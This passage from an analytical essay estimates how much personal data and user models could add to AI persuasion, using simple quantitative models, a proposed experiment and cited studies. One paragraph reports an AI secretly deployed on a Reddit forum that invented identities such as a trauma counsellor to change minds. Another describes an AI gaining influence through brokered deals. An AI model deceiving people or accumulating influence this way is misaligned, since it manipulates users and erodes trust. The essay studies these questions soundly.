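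Differences in quality between messages add a third unknown. Suppose the messages' average effects also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *q*. The best generic message then gains *q* × *m*(*K*) over an average one, and a targeter gains √(*q*² + *r*²*s*²) × *m*(*K*), so

Gain = (√(*q*² + *r*²*s*²) − *q*) × *m*(*K*)

If *q* is 2 points and *s* is 3, a gain of 0.43 requires an accuracy of 0.36 instead of 0.09, and perfect prediction would yield 2.5 points instead of 4.6. A fairly good user model can therefore produce only a small gain when the generic messages are strong.

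### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could directly measure how much people differ in their responses to messages by showing each person many of them. To keep one message from influencing reactions to the next, they could spread the messages across many separate issues while reusing a few kinds of argument, such as savings, fairness, expert opinion and a personal story.

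Suppose 2,000 people each read 40 messages over several sessions, each on a different issue. Researchers randomly assign one of four kinds of argument to each issue, so that each person reads ten of each kind. People rate each issue before and after reading. The researchers then split the issues into two halves and calculate, within each half, how much more each person moves for one kind of argument than for the others. If Dev really is more open to arguments about savings, they should move him more in both halves, while a difference due to chance variation in his ratings should not repeat.

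With random variation of 10 points in each rating, the correlation between the two halves would be about 0.18 if *s* is 3 points and practically zero if *s* is 0.3. With 2,000 people, the standard error would be about 0.02, so these cases would be easy to distinguish. The experiment would need 80,000 short messages, fewer than the number of conversations in the British project.

The second stage would test the user model. The model would receive each person's reactions to the 40 messages, along with any other data, and choose the kind of argument for ten new issues. For comparison, people would receive the best generic message on a random half of those issues. If the first stage showed large differences between people but the model's choices were barely more persuasive than the generic messages, the small gains would reflect a weak user model. If the first stage showed almost no differences,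 the limit would be real, at least for these kinds of argument. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) already addresses the prediction step, using profiles generated from a user's history.

This design would miss reactions to a single fact, such as the 1:20 bus that solves the nurse's problem. Researchers could look for such reactions by testing several paraphrases of the same specific message weeks apart and checking whether the same people reacted strongly each time. The result would still apply only to the messages tested. Reactions to a completely different message might vary more from person to person.

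A researcher can erase a simulated listener's memory and show it another message, but would still need to measure each listener repeatedly. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion benchmark with 1,000 AI personas, each persona went through the same kind of interaction three times. With one method of persuasion, between 25% and 58% of the personas were sometimes persuaded and sometimes not, depending on which language model played them. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, the figure would have been 75%. Testing each persona only once would therefore make personas seem to differ much more than they do.

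### What more messages could add

A persuader might write more messages to gain more than a perfect user model could with ten. An AI can write a million, but the returns diminish quickly if reactions follow a bell curve. The table shows gains in points for equally good messages.

| Number of messages | *m* | Today's user model | Perfect model, *s* = 3 | Perfect model, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
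| 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 14.6 | 1.5 |

Going from ten messages to a million roughly triples the gain. If heterogeneity is low, even a perfect user model with a million messages gains only 1.5 points. All these figures are too high for a real persuader, because nobody can write a million unrelated arguments for a bus pass.

The bell curve may be a bad assumption. In a distribution with fat tails, extreme reactions are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, one message in 10,000 might move a particular person by 30 points because it touches on something very important to them. In an experiment with ten messages, only about one person in 1,000 would have such a message in their set, so the average would hardly change. Among a million messages, each person would have about 100. Small experiments could then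 find only modest variation in how people react to messages, even though a persuader with enough messages could have a very large effect.

The persuader would still have to find the right message. Suppose a user model recognizes 90% of these rare messages but also wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. Out of a million messages, it flags 90 rare ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones. A message picked from those it flags has less than a 1% chance of being rare, and the average gain is only 0.27 points. To be right half the time, the model could wrongly flag only about one ordinary message in 11,000. It would have to learn to be that accurate from very few examples, since hardly anyone would have seen the message that works on them. Fat tails therefore make an excellent user model far more valuable, but may add almost nothing to the value of a good one.

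Fat tails can also help a generic campaign, which sends everyone the same message. Shchetkina and Berman simulated a case in which nine out of ten messages have the same average effect and the rest vary widely. When there are only a few messages, most are equally good on average, and personalization has room to help. As more are added, it becomes likely that one has an outstanding average effect, and sending that one to everyone is hard to beat. In these simulations, adding messages eventually reduced the gain from personalization, even for a persuader who knew exactly how each person would react.

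### The case for large gains

Damon Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to persuade people is to offer them something that really is in their interest, which does not depend on finding better words. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades between them and take a share of the benefit. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades. Johnson found senators the assignments they wanted and gained power, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him. Binder expects an AI to do this on a much larger scale. Each successful deal would lead people to tell it more about what they want, which would help it find the next one.

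In this argument, the user model raises the ceiling on persuasion. A deal that suits one person may be worthless to everyone else, so the best offer varies greatly from person to person. This fits the large gain from tailored arguments in the stock-ranking experiment. The argument applies less to a message about NATO, because the sender usually has nothing to trade. Existing experiments don't test the argument, because the AI could choose what to say but not what to offer.

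Private data could also help with timing. *Sensed but Not Told* points out that bodily signals can track changes within a person as well as differences between people. If the effect of the late-bus text on Dev varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points, a city that could recognize the best of 30 evenings would gain about 6 points over sending it on a random evening. The headset study gives a little evidence that an AI can use such signals. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs that GPT-4 Turbo was adapting to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when it had both the signals and instructions to use them, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instructions alone. This makes it less likely that the instructions alone changed the AI's style, although the judges did not assess whether it had read people's emotions correctly.

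An AI that learns from every reply can also plan several steps ahead. Ten options at each of seven turns give ten million possible conversations, but *m* for ten million is only 5.3, and many of these conversations would be nearly identical. Planning is more promising when an early step makes a later one possible, because searching among finished messages cannot produce that gain. For example, a question about working hours could reveal that a night bus would help.

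In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) expects AI to exceed the best human persuaders without "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack human thinking the way malicious code hijacks a program. Linch imagines something like a better politician or diplomat, and counts sustained relationships and changing what people expect others to do as forms of persuasion. For instance, a general deciding whether to join a coup cares about what the other generals will do. To persuade that general, an AI needs a model of the whole group, and none of the personalization experiments has tested such a model.

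Linch (2026) also argues, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, that experiments don't show everything current models can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's internal test, raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly used it on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile for changing minds. It also invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The tests measured different things, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. But a persuader willing to lie can tailor its claimed identity, as well as its argument, to the listener, and ethics rules keep most researchers from testing that.

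### The case against large gains

A user model has no effect on someone who never reads the message. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls laboratory experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average effect on the targeted voters would be 0.17 points. Making its arguments 5% more persuasive, as personal data did in Britain, would raise the average to 0.18 points, while doubling the response rate would raise it to 0.34. On these figures, a user model would be much more useful for getting people to reply than for choosing arguments.

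Tadepalli's election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But many other things affect elections, and most of this money went on advertisements rather than on conversations that used a model of each voter. Linch largely agrees with Tadepalli about the present, placing AI between the median person and a professional at real-world persuasion. They differ mainly about how long AI will remain less persuasive in the real world than in the laboratory.

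Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, also sees attention as a bottleneck, and thinks that changing an opinion someone already holds is even harder. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, notes that personalizing answers "did not do very much" in the British conversations, while adding facts did. A good user model could help a campaign find undecided people, but that gain would come from choosing a better audience, not from personalizing the messages.

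Attitudes also drift back after persuasion. In the debaters' experiment, an effect of 12.9 points fell to 1.9 after five to ten months, a loss of about 6% a week if it faded steadily. If an AI talked to someone every week and personal data added 0.43 points each time, the total gain from personalization would level off at about 7 points at that rate of fading. On the same assumptions, the generic chatbot's effect would level off at more than 140 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so repeated conversations must have sharply diminishing returns. Nobody has measured whether the gain from personalization shrinks faster or more slowly than the rest of the effect.

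Long plans are also difficult because people's lives are unpredictable. Dev may change jobs, buy a car or quarrel with the friend whose opinion he trusts. If a forecast of his reactions loses a tenth of its remaining accuracy every week, only about 12% is left after 20 weeks. An AI in constant contact could update its model after each conversation, but it would then be responding to events more than carrying out a plan. Greater intelligence would help only with the part of his future that today's data can predict.

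Finally, if two campaigns with equally good user models address the same voters, much of what each gains will cancel out. Binder notes that competing AIs would also have to make people better offers, and that a "guardian-angel AI" could compare those offers on a person's behalf. But Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, because an AI that understands people slightly better finds better deals and can use the money and influence it gains to improve its position further. A small advantage in user modelling could then grow into a large one, even if it added less than half a point to any single conversation.
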